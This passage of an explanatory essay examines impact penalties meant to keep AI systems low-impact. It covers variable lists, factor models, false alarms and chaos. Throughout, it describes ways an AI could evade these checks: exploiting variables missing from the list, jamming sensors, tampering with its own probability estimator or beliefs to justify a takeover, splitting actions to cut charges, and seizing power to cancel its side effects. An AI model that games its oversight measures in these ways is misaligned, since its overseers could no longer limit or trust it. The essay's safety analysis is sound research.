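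Furman's estimate also shows that a headline variable can move very little during an enormous change. The buildout is set to be among the largest peacetime investment expansions in American history, and by late 2026 spending on it was running 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. But about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which does not add to US GDP. Narrower variables moved much more. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, report that demand from data centres has driven up memory chip prices, and that AI has affected prices enough to raise headline inflation. They find only small effects on employment and productivity so far. Someone tracking GDP but not memory chip prices would have missed most of the boom, which is an argument for Armstrong and Levinstein's insistence on breadth.

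A thousand AIs can change a national total even if each one's effect is too small to show up in it. Armstrong and Levinstein recognize that a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, but they call this a patch for one problem and say they have no proof that no others remain. Adding variables to the list wouldn't help, because each AI is penalized only for the difference it makes itself.

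People's knowledge of the AI also links the start signal to the variables on the list. To weaken this link, Armstrong and Levinstein would seal the AI in a box, mainly so that nobody outside can tell it is active. Any visible effect would then come from the AI's decisions rather than its mere existence. However, large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI estimates their power from satellite images of their cooling equipment and sometimes from thermal imagery. Share prices may also react to news about the AI. By Furman's count, seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's launch. If a leading laboratory's new system failed to start and word got out, a US share index might well move even though the AI had done nothing.

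### Variables that carry information far away

Armstrong and Levinstein give tests for a variable to pass, but no procedure for finding candidate variables. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has worked on the closely related question of why people describe the world in terms of things like trees and temperatures when they could divide it up in countless other ways. His answer is that a good summary of a system keeps the information that is relevant to things far away from it and drops the rest.

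A sealed tank of gas contains an astronomical number of molecules. Their exact positions affect their immediate neighbours, but collisions soon scramble that information, and somebody across the room can learn little about the gas beyond its temperature, its pressure and what it is made of. More formally, let x be the complete state of the gas and y the state of things far away. A summary S(x) is good enough if

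P(y | x) = P(y | S(x)),

which means that anyone who knows the summary gains nothing further about y from the positions of the molecules. The natural summary is the smallest one for which this holds. Information passing along a chain of neighbours can get lost at each link, but later links cannot restore it, so over a long distance only the most robust quantities get through.

A list built with this rule would put worlds in the same cell when they agree on every such summary. It would leave out the changes that troubled Armstrong in 2012, such as the rearranged atoms of the sun, without relying on human preferences to exclude them. Wentworth also proposed the "natural abstraction hypothesis", that many different kinds of mind will settle on roughly the same summaries. If this is right, an AI and its designers would tend to agree on what the variables mean.

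The designers would still have to decide what distance counts as "far". A broken vase matters to someone in the next room, but nobody could detect it from Mars. The list would also have too many variables, because every stone has a position and a mass. The rule gives no reason to care more about a city than about a gravel pit with the same number of objects.

Information that travels far may also have little to do with what matters. Armstrong and Levinstein come close to this problem in another of their measures, which treats an AI as low-impact if later observers could not tell that it had ever run. They give the example of an inhabitant of 19th-century London of whom no record remains, and conclude that this person probably had very little impact. That is correct in terms of information, but if an AI had killed that person, it would have done something terrible that might not show up in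 the variables surviving today.

### Variables that people can understand

In the LessWrong post *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems*, Q Home (2025) starts from human abilities instead, and proposes that by default people care only about variables they could, in principle, easily comprehend or influence. People in the past could not have pursued something that was too hard to understand or affect, so it could not have become one of their values. New values grow out of older ones, so they too stay connected to something simple.

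On this view, a thing is easier to comprehend if it moves slowly and smoothly and has few separate parts, and easier to influence if simple actions change it. *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems* applies this to diamonds. People are most likely to care about the diamond itself or how it looks. They are less likely to care about its individual atoms, which are too small to handle, even less likely to care about the photons bouncing off it, which are too fast, and least likely to care about quantum entanglements between its atoms and other objects.

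The post also illustrates this idea with a search used in video games. A player who wants infinite lives can scan all the values in the computer's memory, lose a life, and discard every value that didn't fall. The player then gains a life and discards every value that didn't rise. After a few rounds only a handful of values are left, and one of them is the number of lives. Q Home thinks a similar filter could find the variables people care about by discarding everything that doesn't change in simple ways.

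Q Home also applies the ranking to low impact, by treating effects that only the finer variables can explain as undesirable by default. An AI told to make all cars pink may use paint, because people readily understand spots of paint, but it must not steer individual water droplets in the air to create the illusion of pink cars. Armstrong's list would not detect the droplets unless they affected a variable on it, so Q Home's ranking adds a check that the list lacks.

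The commenter TsviBT objected that people do value things they never fully understand. TsviBT's example was friendship, which people value partly because a friend is another mind and can always surprise them. Q Home replied that people then care about comprehensible properties of an incomprehensible thing, and compared a friend to a computer's random number generator. Wanting the generator to be in one specific state may be beyond anyone's understanding, but wanting it to keep running its current algorithm, whatever that is, is easy to understand. TsviBT answered that Q Home was then no longer talking about human values, only about the forms they take in the short term.

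Q Home's reply is reasonable, since people can want to protect things they cannot describe, but it is less useful to someone writing a list. "My friend is still the same person" is easy to understand but about as hard to define as "love". The amount of iron in the atmosphere is easy to define, but it is of little interest to anyone. Q Home's principle can pick out variables that people understand, and the designers would still have to turn them into something an AI can estimate.

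Another commenter, Davidmanheim, pointed out that people pursued delicious food for thousands of years without understanding the chemistry of food or the brain. Q Home said that caring about the chemicals that produce a taste is much more complicated than caring about the taste itself. But Q Home conceded that judgments of beauty or taste depend on "inscrutable brain machinery", and that this conflicts with the claim that a few simple properties can measure how comprehensible something is. In Q Home's view, this conflict need not defeat the approach, because an AI can obey "don't kill everyone" without knowing what makes a film good.

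Another objection is that choosing simple variables requires a language in which to measure simplicity, and something simple in the AI's language may be complicated in ours. Pink paint seems simple only because society already has factories that make it. The commenter argued that an AI starting from nothing could probably learn to manipulate human minds before it could recreate a paint company's supply chain. Q Home answered that there are many somewhat different scales of complexity, all shared by people and the AI, and that designers can start with properties that are definitely easy for people to understand. Q Home has not formalized the scale, so nobody can yet check whether starting there would be enough.

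Even with an agreed scale, ease of understanding is a poor guide to importance. In Q Home's ranking, anger is easier to comprehend and influence than love, and a chair is easier than a fly. The designers would have to use their own sense of what matters to decide where on the scale to stop and how heavily to weight each variable.

### Short lists for software agents

Designers of an AI agent that works through software can shorten the list by including only the few things the agent can act on. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes charging such agents for each risky action before they take it, much as an insurer would. A contract names the parts of the world that count, such as financial ledgers, permanent databases, messages to outsiders, legal commitments, security permissions and live production systems. The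 agent is charged for an action if it changes the probabilities for at least one of these, compared with doing nothing, and the agent cannot freely and immediately undo the change by itself. It would be charged for paying an invoice or writing to a database, but not for its private reasoning.

Each action also has a "safe default", which the contract fixes in advance so that nobody can choose a flattering comparison afterwards. The default for sending an email is saving a draft, and the default for deleting a database table is logging the proposed deletion. The charge for an action a with default a⁰ is

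c(a) = ρ(L if the agent does a) − ρ(L if it does a⁰).

L is the eventual loss, and ρ is a risk measure that turns an uncertain loss into a single number. If c(a) is negative, the charge is zero. The agent starts with a budget, and a gate allows an action only if a cautious upper estimate of its charge is within the remaining budget. Otherwise the system blocks the action, substitutes the default or asks a person. Chen proves that the total charges for the actions carried out never exceed the initial budget, as long as the upper estimates hold.

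This resembles Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty in comparing what happens with what would have happened otherwise. But choosing L requires a judgment about what is bad, and choosing ρ requires one about how much to fear rare disasters. Suppose a payment has a 1% chance of losing $10,000 and its default loses nothing, so the expected loss is $100. Chen's standard choice of ρ is (1/γ) log E[exp(γL)], where E is the expected value and a higher γ means more caution. With γ at 0.0001 per dollar the charge is about $170, and with γ at 0.001 it is about $5,400. Somebody has to choose γ, because the probabilities alone don't determine the right value.

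Chen claims that an agent cannot lower its total charge by splitting one large action into many small ones, provided they all fall within the same "underwriting boundary", such as one company over one period. The agent may still be able to lower it by splitting the actions between companies or routing them through other agents, unless the contract prevents this. Chen adds that the charges won't necessarily improve outcomes overall, because an agent that avoids one expensive action may do something worse elsewhere.

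The short list is practical because a business already knows roughly what its software can damage and what the damage would cost. But it doesn't count anything the business leaves out. An agent that only reads a confidential file adds no charge, because reading changes none of the six kinds of thing that Chen names. A stranger's loss raises the charge only if the people who wrote the contract included it in L.

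## How many variables would be enough?

### The numbers proposed

Nobody has worked out how many variables the list needs. In 2012, *The mathematics of reduced impact* introduced the idea as "Twenty (million) questions", and in the discussion that followed Armstrong mentioned both "a few million" constraints and a "20 billion question approach". Armstrong and Levinstein think constraining a superintelligent AI will take "millions if not billions" of variables, but they don't derive either figure. A list can reach billions with far fewer quantities, because each quantity counts as a separate variable on each date. Twenty million quantities recorded weekly for twenty years make about twenty billion variables.

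Armstrong suggested that the designers could use more measurements than there are bits in the AI's source code. A commenter had brought up Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide once somebody is trying to score well on it. Armstrong thought this happens mainly because the measure is much simpler than the thing it stands for, so cheating is easier than doing the job. Under his rule, larger AIs need longer lists. If the parameters count as part of the code, a model with a trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each would need more than eight trillion measurements. Armstrong said the rule guaranteed nothing, and program length is a doubtful basis for it anyway, because a short program can search through an enormous number of plans.

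### The argument from the number of cells

Armstrong and Levinstein base their hope that loopholes will quickly become hard to find on the number of cells, which soon exceeds the number of particles in the reachable universe. Just 266 yes/no variables give 2²⁶⁶ cells, or about 1.2 × 10⁸⁰, and a common estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe is 10⁸⁰. But all 266 variables could be about whether it rains in various towns next Tuesday. An AI could buy every steel mill on Earth without affecting the rain in any of those towns. Adding a 267th town would double the number of cells without making the purchase any harder.

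A better test of a list of variables is what fraction of dangerous plans it misses. Suppose each variable misses 99% of dangerous plans, independently of the others. A thousand variables together then miss 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ of the plans, or about 4 in 100,000, and a million miss practically none. The exponential argument works in this case, even though each variable is weak. But suppose one dangerous plan in a thousand works through something that variables of this kind never respond to. The list will then always miss at least one in a thousand, however many similar variables the designers add. Even a tiny fraction may be too many, because the AI searches for the plan with the highest score rather than choosing at random, and a capable AI may find the one in a billion that the list misses.

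Meeting a million constraints at once is also easier than it sounds, because the baseline for each variable is what it would do without the AI. The AI therefore has to deal with a constraint only if its plan would disturb that variable. This differs from opening a combination lock with a million dials, where nearly all the dials start in the wrong position and have to be moved.

### How much do a few factors explain?

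The exponential argument needs variables that respond to different things. Economic variables often respond to the same things, and economists measure how far they do so with factor models. In a factor model, each series is a weighted mix of a few shared influences, called factors, plus a part of its own:

xᵢ = λᵢ₁F₁ + … + λᵢᵣFᵣ + eᵢ

Here xᵢ is a series such as the monthly growth of industrial production, F₁ to Fᵣ are the factors, the λs are the weights, and eᵢ is the part specific to that series. The usual method first finds the factor that accounts for the most variation across all the series, then the factor that accounts for the most of what is left, and so on.

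A short list of headline figures can be very redundant. In a 1977 study by Christopher Sims and Thomas Sargent, two factors explained at least 80% of the variance of major US variables, including unemployment, industrial production and wholesale prices (cited in Stock and Watson, 2005, *Implications of Dynamic Factor Models for VAR Analysis*).

A few factors explain less of the variation in longer lists of variables. *FRED-MD* (McCracken and Ng, 2015) describes a public database of 134 monthly US series. Eight factors explain 47.6% of the variation in them. The first, which mostly tracks output and employment, explains 15.9%, and the next two explain about 7% each. The first factor explains almost the same share, 15.6%, in an older dataset that Stock and Watson used. In *A Korean Macroeconomic Database for Data-Rich Policy Analysis and U.S.--Korea Dependence* (2025), four factors explain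 about 30% of the variation in a set of monthly Korean series.

Individual series differ widely from the average. McCracken and Ng's eight factors explain more than half of the variation in 68 of the 134 series, but about 90% of the variation in 22 others, including the prices of clothing and medical care, is specific to each series. McCracken and Ng see a case for dropping such series, because noisy data can make the estimates of the factors worse. Designers of an impact penalty would have reason to keep them, since an AI could change these series while keeping all the others steady.

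The 134 series therefore carry much more information than eight variables would, but less than 134 independent ones, and some of their apparently independent movement is probably measurement error. A list of billions would be more repetitive. Statistical agencies don't publish billions of distinct economic series, so the designers would have to fill the list with variables such as the hourly air pressure in every square kilometre, most of which could be guessed from neighbouring values.

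### Why a redundant variable can still be worth listing

Factor models describe how series moved in the past, when no AI was interfering with them. Jobs, factory output and electricity use fall together in a recession because the same shock hits all three. An AI that built factories without workers would raise output and electricity use but might leave the number of jobs unchanged. A designer who dropped output from the list because employment seemed to cover it would miss the rise in output.

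Dunson (2026), in *Bayesian precision factor models for high-dimensional macroeconomic time series*, separates shared shocks from direct links in 100 quarterly US series. A single component explains 41% of their variance, much more than the first factor's share in the monthly data, perhaps because Dunson chose widely reported indicators and because most of them moved sharply together in the pandemic. When the other 98 series are held fixed, only 26 of the 4,950 pairs still show a clear relationship, and in all 26 both series belong to the same official category, such as interest rates. Among US Treasury rates, each maturity is directly related only to the next shorter and the next longer one.

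This is consistent with the idea that most of the series move together because they share shocks, in which case changing one would not necessarily change the others, but it doesn't prove that idea. Dunson had only 100 quarters of data to estimate the relationships between 100 series, so the test could have missed many weak links, and a relationship that passes it still may not be causal.

A redundant variable can also make interference with its partner easier to detect. For example, two interest rates, each measured in standard deviations, might have a correlation of 0.95. If an AI raises one of them by one standard deviation, that rate looks ordinary on its own, because it is at least that far from its average about a third of the time. But the gap between the two rates has a standard deviation of only √(2 × 0.05), or about 0.32, so a gap of 1 is more than three times its usual size. A penalty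 that treats each variable separately would miss this unless the designers listed the gap as another variable.

Some redundancy is arithmetical. If the list contains the number of jobs in every region, the national total adds nothing, because no AI can change the total without changing a region. Other redundancy may depend on how turbulent the period is. *The Spurious Factor Dilemma* (2025) analyses 128 monthly US series in four-year periods. Two factors are enough for 2012 to 2016, while 2008 to 2012 and 2020 to 2024 may need as many as nine. The extra factors may be artefacts of a few extreme values. If they are real, series that look interchangeable in calm years move differently in a crisis, and designers who used calm years to shorten their list would have cut too many variables.

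### False alarms

Adding variables weakens the penalty under the paper's own formula. Versions that score each variable separately avoid this problem, but each added variable is still another chance for an error to look like an effect. The AI has to estimate each variable's value in a world with the AI and in one without it. If it uses simulations, the two estimates will rarely match exactly, even for a variable that its plan doesn't affect.

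Suppose these errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The largest overestimate will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations on a list of 100 variables, 4.9 on a list of a million and 6 on a list of a billion. If the penalty is the largest change in any variable, designers using the billion-variable list have to ignore changes below roughly six standard deviations, or a harmless plan will be penalized. A real change of five standard deviations would then go unpenalized. Still, the threshold rises by only about a quarter when the list grows from a million variables to a billion.

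Errors are a bigger problem when the changes are added up. On a list of a billion variables, the errors alone would add about 800 million standard deviations to the total. The designers could subtract that average, but the total would still vary by about 19,000 standard deviations from one set of simulations to the next. If a plan moved a single variable by 1,000 standard deviations, which could be a catastrophe, nobody could tell from the total. An AI could cancel much of the error by using the same random events in both simulations, but only to the extent that its plan left those events unchanged.

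A false alarm can also come from a correct prediction. Armstrong gave the example of a company that makes safe AIs and will go public just after it publishes the results of its first test. The AI being tested can predict that the stock market will react to its success, so it expects a large penalty for doing anything useful and does nothing. A longer list of variables is more likely to include one that, like stock prices, would react to the AI's success.

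Armstrong's remedy was to choose variables that are too chaotic for the AI to predict after a small disturbance, such as the market's volatility rather than its level. These variables should still respond predictably to a large disturbance and be likely to reveal an AI that misbehaves, and there should be a great many of them. Armstrong called this "a tall order" and worried most that there might not be enough such variables to cover all the ways an AI could misbehave.

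*Safe impact measure* (Yudkowsky, 2015) defines the problem so that a safe measure must register every change people might care about, without raising so many false alarms that no plan counts as low impact. Counting every particle an action affects fails the second condition, as does comparing exact worlds, because even a sneeze slightly affects distant galaxies through gravity. Extending the list of variables towards everything in the universe would bring this problem back.

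Yudkowsky would also like the measure to count any large influence as high impact, even if the AI suddenly had perfect control over every particle in the universe. A list of coarse variables fails this test, because an AI with that much control could hold every listed variable at its expected value and rearrange everything else.

The number of false alarms also depends on the AI's abilities. In the discussion under Arbital's *Low impact*, one participant feared that any check strong enough to catch disasters would produce "a huge number of false positives", because a limited AI would not know enough to tell disasters from false alarms. An AI with a good model of the world makes smaller errors and can work with a longer list of variables, but it is also better at finding loopholes.

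### Small shifts across many variables

A long list of variables can reveal widespread changes that are too small to detect in any one of them. Suppose a plan raises each of 10,000 independent variables by 0.1 standard deviations. The shifts add up to 10,000 × 0.1 = 1,000, while the standard deviation of the total is only √10,000 = 100, because independent ups and downs largely cancel out. The plan therefore raises the total by 10 of its own standard deviations. A penalty based on the largest single change would register only 0.1 standard deviations.

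This requires knowing which way each variable should move. An observer who didn't know would have to square the deviations, so that rises and falls both counted, and the total would be only about 0.7 standard deviations higher than usual. The AI has an advantage because it predicts how its own plan will affect each variable.

The result also depends heavily on the variables being independent. In Dunson's data, the median absolute correlation between two series is 0.30. The table shows the result if every pair among the 10,000 variables has a correlation of 0.3, assuming that the AI combines them in the most revealing way.

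| What the plan does | Variables independent | Every pair correlated at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Raises all 10,000 by 0.1 standard deviations | 10 | 0.18 |
| Raises half and lowers half by 0.1 standard deviations | 10 | 12 |

When all the variables tend to rise together, a plan that raises them all looks like a slightly better year than usual. Even a billion such variables would not raise the 0.18 to 0.2. A plan that raises half of them and lowers the other half breaks this pattern, so it stands out more than it would among independent variables. A long list of economic variables would therefore be poor at detecting an AI whose effects resembled a mild boom, but good at detecting one that moved the economy in an unfamiliar way.

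### The 2012 argument about loopholes

Armstrong was confident in long lists partly because it was hard to imagine how to beat one. In the discussion under *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong was certain of being able to find a loophole in any wish for immortality, but wrote "I wouldn't know where to begin" about getting around a few million constraints.

A commenter replied by citing the computer scientist Tony Hoare's remark that a designer can make software so simple that it obviously has no faults, or so complicated that it has no obvious faults. On this view, not knowing where to look for a loophole does not count in a design's favour. Armstrong agreed that this was a good point but argued that the absence of an obvious flaw must still be some evidence of safety. The commenter accepted that a complicated system with no obvious flaw is better than one with an obvious flaw,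 but saw no reason to prefer it to a simpler system.

They agreed that the question was testable. Armstrong suggested toy problems in which an AI with as many resources as possible would look for a way round the constraints. The commenter preferred a test with people, in which a group would build a network of interlocking constraints and someone three standard deviations more intelligent would try to get round it. Each attempt, including carrying out the plan, would take a few days, and the group would not repair the network between attempts. The commenter guessed that each attempt would have about a 1% chance of success, and so expected one to succeed within a year.

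If an attempt takes three days, the average wait is 300 days, and the chance of a success within a year is about 70%. The 1% is an untested guess, and the calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. A real AI might be caught after its first failure, which would leave it worse off than the loophole-seeker. But it could also try out thousands of plans in its own model of the world before carrying one out, and its advantage in intelligence might be much greater than the seeker's. Asked what result to expect, Armstrong answered, "I really don't know", and added that the seeker would do much better if partial success counted.

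Armstrong's main answer was that the AI would have little reason to look for loopholes. If a modest plan already scores 0.99 out of 1 on a bounded goal, a takeover can add at most 0.01, so the list needs to register only a little of the takeover's impact to deter it. The AI can also always do nothing, whereas the human in the commenter's experiment has no better option than to look for loopholes.

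This answer depends on the modest plan having a very low penalty. Suppose false alarms and trivial effects add 0.3 to its penalty, so that its total is 0.69. A plan that avoided the penalty altogether could then gain up to 0.31 instead of 0.01. An AI that always picks the highest total would take a loophole with no penalty even for a gain of 0.0001. Yudkowsky objected in the same discussion that a huge penalty covering the whole world gives an AI a reason to gain power. The AI might spread nanotechnology everywhere to cancel its accidental effects and force the variables back onto their expected course.

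Christiano, who also doubted that the proposal would be useful in practice, thought this objection could be answered. Because the AI can always do nothing, the designers need a measure that meets two conditions. The penalty for a nanotechnology project must reliably be at least as large as the greatest reward the task can give, and the penalty for some useful plan must be smaller than that plan's reward. Adding variables makes the first condition easier to meet if they respond to something the existing variables miss, but it also causes more false alarms, which make the second condition harder to meet.

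## How would the agent know what its actions do to these variables?

### Forecasts and readings

An AI chooses a plan before carrying it out, so it has to calculate R in advance, from forecasts. Instruments couldn't replace these forecasts, because only one of the two worlds, with the AI or without it, happens. If the AI runs, nobody can use a barometer in Dhaka to measure what the air pressure there would have been without it.

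A penalty needs no forecast if it compares the world with its starting state. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) tried this with agents in small grid worlds, including some worlds that kept producing new patterns at random. The penalty made the agents destroy more of these patterns, because removing a new pattern brought the grid closer to its starting state. An agent that forecast how the grid would change without it would have expected new patterns to appear and had no such reason to remove them.

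The forecast for the switched-off world assumes that the signal fails, so it also includes the likely causes of that failure. A participant in the discussion under *The mathematics of reduced impact* imagined leaving the decision to a politician who has promised to start the AI. If the AI stays off, the most likely explanation may be that the politician has a brain tumour, so the AI would be comparing a world where it is on with a world where the politician is sick. The signal should therefore depend on something as random as possible, ideally a quantum event. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that the forecasts could be based on what switching on the AI would *cause* rather than what it would be evidence for, but they use ordinary conditional probability for simplicity.

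### Estimating first and subtracting second

Under Armstrong's rule, the AI estimates both probabilities before subtracting them, so chaotic effects it can't predict don't add to the penalty. Suppose a hurricane is going to hit exactly one of 100 coastal towns, and running the AI will change which one, but the AI has no idea which town will be hit in either case. Each town then has a 1% chance of being hit with or without the AI, so the difference is zero for every town.

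If the AI estimated the difference directly, the penalty would be close to its maximum, because the hurricane would hit different towns in the two worlds 99% of the time. The penalty would be just as high for every other plan that stirs the air, including harmless ones.

Naiff and Goel give an example of a formula that works the other way round:

D = E[max over i of |φᵢ(s) − φᵢ(b)|]

Here φᵢ(s) is the value of variable i in the world where the AI acts, φᵢ(b) is its value in the baseline, and E is the average over the outcomes the AI considers possible. The AI finds the largest gap in each possible case, then averages these gaps. A relocated hurricane produces a large gap in nearly every case, so averaging doesn't remove it. Naiff and Goel also write that an impact measure should count only predictable effects, but their example doesn't meet that requirement.

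But estimating first can hide an effect that the AI knows about. Suppose the AI forecasts a world population of 8.3 billion next year, with a standard deviation of 50 million because nobody has counted everyone. It also knows that one of its plans would kill exactly a million people. With that plan, the forecast is the same bell curve shifted down by a fiftieth of a standard deviation. The two curves overlap almost completely, and the total variation distance between them is only 0.008.

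The designers could also have the AI calculate each variable's average value in each world and subtract one average from the other. The table compares the three methods.

| What the plan does | Estimate probabilities, then subtract | Estimate the difference directly | Subtract the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a hurricane to a different, unknown town | 0 | close to the maximum | 0 |
| Kills a million people, when the population is uncertain by 50 million | 0.008 | 1 million people | 1 million people |
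| Adds or removes a billion people, with equal chances | close to 1 | 1 billion people | 0 |

Subtracting averages detects the deaths and leaves out the hurricane, but it does not detect the gamble in the last row. Using it alongside the comparison of probabilities would cover all three cases. A simpler fix for the middle row is to use the year's deaths as the variable instead of population size, which removes the uncertainty about the starting population. If the AI can forecast the year's deaths with a standard deviation of one million, the distance rises from 0.008 to 0.38.

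In 2012, one commenter suggested running the world with and without the AI and comparing the results. The example was Conway's Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off by fixed rules. The AI would control a block of 25 squares, and the designers would count the squares that differed between the two runs. Others replied that the count would not be very informative, because small disturbances spread across the board. They added that an AI with incomplete knowledge of the board would have to work with probabilities anyway, even though the rules involve no randomness.

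### The sneeze and the hurricane

Yudkowsky's prediction that an AI would gain power to cancel its accidental effects was based on chaos. In his view, any tiny physical event, even a transistor switching in the AI's computer, has effects that keep growing, so the AI will always have changed the world a great deal. In his example under *The mathematics of reduced impact*, an AI answers "yes" when asked whether a computer program ever halts. The sight of the word makes somebody sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI realizes this, breaks out of its box and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane.

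Christiano replied that the penalty depends on the AI's beliefs, and that moving a few electrons hardly changes what it should expect. He suggested thinking of a hurricane as the XOR of a million yes/no events, which is "yes" when an odd number of them are "yes". Changing any one event, such as the sneeze, would then change whether the hurricane happens. But someone who knows about the sneeze and is unsure about the other events can still predict almost nothing about the hurricane.

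If the events are independent, the change in the hurricane's probability when the AI flips one of them is

|2p₂ − 1| × |2p₃ − 1| × … × |2pₙ − 1|

where p₂ to pₙ are the AI's probabilities for the other events. If even one of these is a fair coin flip, its factor is zero and so is the whole product. If the AI is 99% sure about each of the other 999,999 events, every factor is 0.98 and the product is about 10⁻⁸⁷⁷⁴. The AI would have to be wrong about each event only once in a million times for the product to reach 0.14. Real weather is not an XOR, but Christiano thought the argument would work for anything that is sensitive enough to many separate inputs.

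A participant called Wedrifid objected that physics determines whether the hurricane happens, and that a "background probability" only reflects somebody's ignorance. This is a fair point about hurricanes, but the penalty uses the AI's forecasts, which do reflect its ignorance. Christiano and Wedrifid did not settle the disagreement.

In Yudkowsky's story, the AI also *realizes* what the sneeze did. An AI that recalculated R every day could learn from weather reports that its answer had saved Florida, and its penalty would then rise sharply. Christiano avoided this by basing the penalty on what the AI expects when it chooses its plan, so nothing it learns later can raise the penalty. But an AI with a penalty fixed in this way has no reason to stop if it discovers halfway through that its plan is doing harm. Christiano also acknowledged "huge problems" in defining a goal through an AI's beliefs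 and in keeping such a system stable.

### Consequences the AI can foresee

Wedrifid then replaced the sneeze with a chain of events that the AI could predict. Somebody asks whether a program halts, and a "yes" happens to prove a theorem. The theorem leads to a discovery in applied physics and then to a new way of producing energy, which transforms society. Refusing to answer might be worse, because it would show how much the answer matters. The AI concludes that it must limit the change, and the story ends with "BOOM!" Yudkowsky congratulated Wedrifid, since a single predictable effect is enough to get around the XOR argument. Yudkowsky's own example would have been an answer that makes a researcher break up with a partner, after which the AI goes to great lengths to reunite them.

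The designers can deal with the refusal. In the version under discussion, a random event occasionally blanks the AI's output, and that blank output is the baseline. If people destroy all traces of the AI's reasoning, they can't tell whether a blank output came from a refusal or from the random event, so they react the same way to both. The AI therefore gets no penalty for refusing, and it loses at most the one point that the bounded goal was worth.

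Christiano's own example avoids the problem by ending the penalty after an hour. The penalty counts only changes outside the AI's box. After 30 minutes the operators destroy everything in the box except the answer. They read the answer only after the hour ends, so the penalty doesn't count the answer's consequences. Yudkowsky asked what the impact measure added if the AI's goal already ignored everything after an hour, the answer's length was limited and the computer was destroyed. Christiano described the arrangement as a formal way of saying "stay in the box". He accepted that the AI could still choose a malicious answer, and he doubted that Armstrong's more ambitious version, a low-impact AI that does useful work in the world, was possible.

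Christiano was right about the sneeze, because if the AI can't foresee an effect, its two forecasts already match and it has nothing to cancel. Forcing the world onto a particular path would usually raise the penalty anyway. Suppose the Shanghai index is equally likely to close in any of 100 bins if the AI stays off. If the AI holds the index in any one bin, the total variation distance between the two forecasts is 0.99. To avoid this, the AI would have to leave the index as uncertain as before.

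Wedrifid was right about effects that the AI can foresee. The AI can do nothing, accept the penalty, or give the answer and cancel its consequences. It will cancel them if it can do so without changing any variable on the list. The danger therefore comes from variables missing from the list, and it would be the same in a world without chaos.

### Better forecasters

Armstrong and Levinstein note that an AI's limitations make their approach easier, because effects it can't predict add little to the penalty. But the same action can therefore carry a larger penalty for a more capable AI. In the example of the capricious voter who chose Alice after a breakfast of apricots, an ordinary AI gives Alice a 50% chance of winning whatever it serves. An AI that could perfectly model every voter would know that serving apricots instead of biscuits would elect Alice instead of Bob. Its penalty for serving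 the wrong breakfast could then be as high as for rigging the election.

According to Lindner and colleagues, a heavily weighted penalty stops the agent from acting at all in a chaotic environment. If the designers lower the weight until it acts, the agent may cause real harm, because the penalty can't distinguish harm from chaotic change. Coarser variables don't necessarily help, since chaotic effects can show up in those too. Lindner and colleagues also reject making the agent worse at prediction, because it has to predict the consequences of its actions to avoid side effects.

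Armstrong preferred to fill the list with chaotic variables and penalize the largest deviation in any of them. If the AI can work out its effect on even one of these variables, it predicts a large deviation and does nothing. If the penalty were an average, millions of unaffected variables would dilute that deviation. Armstrong admitted that his approach would not protect against "some types of miracle science".

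The suggestion needs variables that stay unpredictable however capable the AI becomes. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives some support for the existence of such variables. It argues that chaos prevents even an arbitrarily intelligent forecaster from making some reliable predictions, and that some facts about human brains seem to be unpredictable for this reason. But a good forecaster can predict tomorrow's weather, so a chaotic variable has to be measured at a date far enough ahead for small disturbances to have grown.

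An AI also loses the protection of unpredictability if it uses a chaotic system, such as the weather, to attack a target. To aim a hurricane at a town, it has to predict where the hurricane will go, so its forecasts for that town will differ depending on whether it acts. If the town's weather is on the list of variables, the penalty counts the attack. An AI that stirs up the atmosphere at random escapes the penalty for any particular town, but it would still raise the expected number of hurricanes if its interference made them more common. The designers would need to list that number as well as the weather in each place.

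Armstrong's suggestion therefore tends to fail by making the AI useless, which is much safer than the outcome Yudkowsky feared but still means that the paperclips don't get made. An AI that gradually became better at forecasting might work well for years and then stop, because it could now predict how its ordinary work affected some variable that used to look random.

### The quantity and its sensor

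Critics objected in 2012 that an AI might keep an iron sensor's reading steady instead of the iron itself. Calculating R from forecasts removes the AI's reason to interfere with the sensor, but only if the variable refers to the iron.

If the variable refers to the iron itself, an AI that considers jamming the sensor will predict that the iron will rise and that the sensor will fail to show it, so the penalty R will include the rise. If the variable refers to the sensor's reading, the AI will predict an unchanged reading, and jamming the sensor becomes an easy way to lower the penalty.

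To make a variable refer to the iron, the designers have to point to something inside the AI's model of the world. As a commenter under *The mathematics of reduced impact* explained, this is easy if they wrote the model. If the AI builds its model from scratch, the designers don't have that model when they write the goal. They know only what inputs the AI will receive, and if they define the variable in terms of those inputs, the AI can tamper with the inputs.

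Armstrong replied that the designers need to define only physics and position. That works for iron and carbon dioxide, which are made of particular atoms in a particular place, but it works less well for most of the other variables that he and his critics discussed. GDP depends on what counts as a sale, and a population count depends on what counts as a person. Armstrong had said the method would not require a definition of human beings, but a list that includes the population requires at least a rough one.

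An AI that changes its own beliefs is harder to guard against. Armstrong and Levinstein ask what would happen if the AI changed the probability estimator it uses to calculate the penalty. An AI committed to low impact should want its future versions to share that commitment, but they do not find this argument fully reassuring. Careless programming could be disastrous. For example, if the code defines the estimator as whatever comes out of a certain box, the AI can physically modify the box. Even a well-defined estimator may depend on an earlier step that prepares its inputs, and the AI could change that step instead.

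Naiff and Goel think an AI has an even stronger incentive to tamper with its own beliefs about its impact than to tamper with its reward. Tampering with its reward only gives it a better score, but an AI that makes itself believe a takeover would be harmless can also go ahead with the takeover, which may help it with its task.

Honest learning can also cause problems, because as an AI improves its model of the world, the things its variables referred to may no longer appear in the model in the same form. Physicists similarly had to rethink what a particle was when quantum mechanics replaced classical physics. Naiff and Goel suggest waiting until the AI has a good model and then training it on people's judgments of impact, perhaps with a separate classifier so that the training doesn't change the model. This would give the AI a better idea of what the variables mean, but it would bring back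 the human judgments that a value-neutral measure was supposed to avoid.

### How errors in the figures hide an AI's effects

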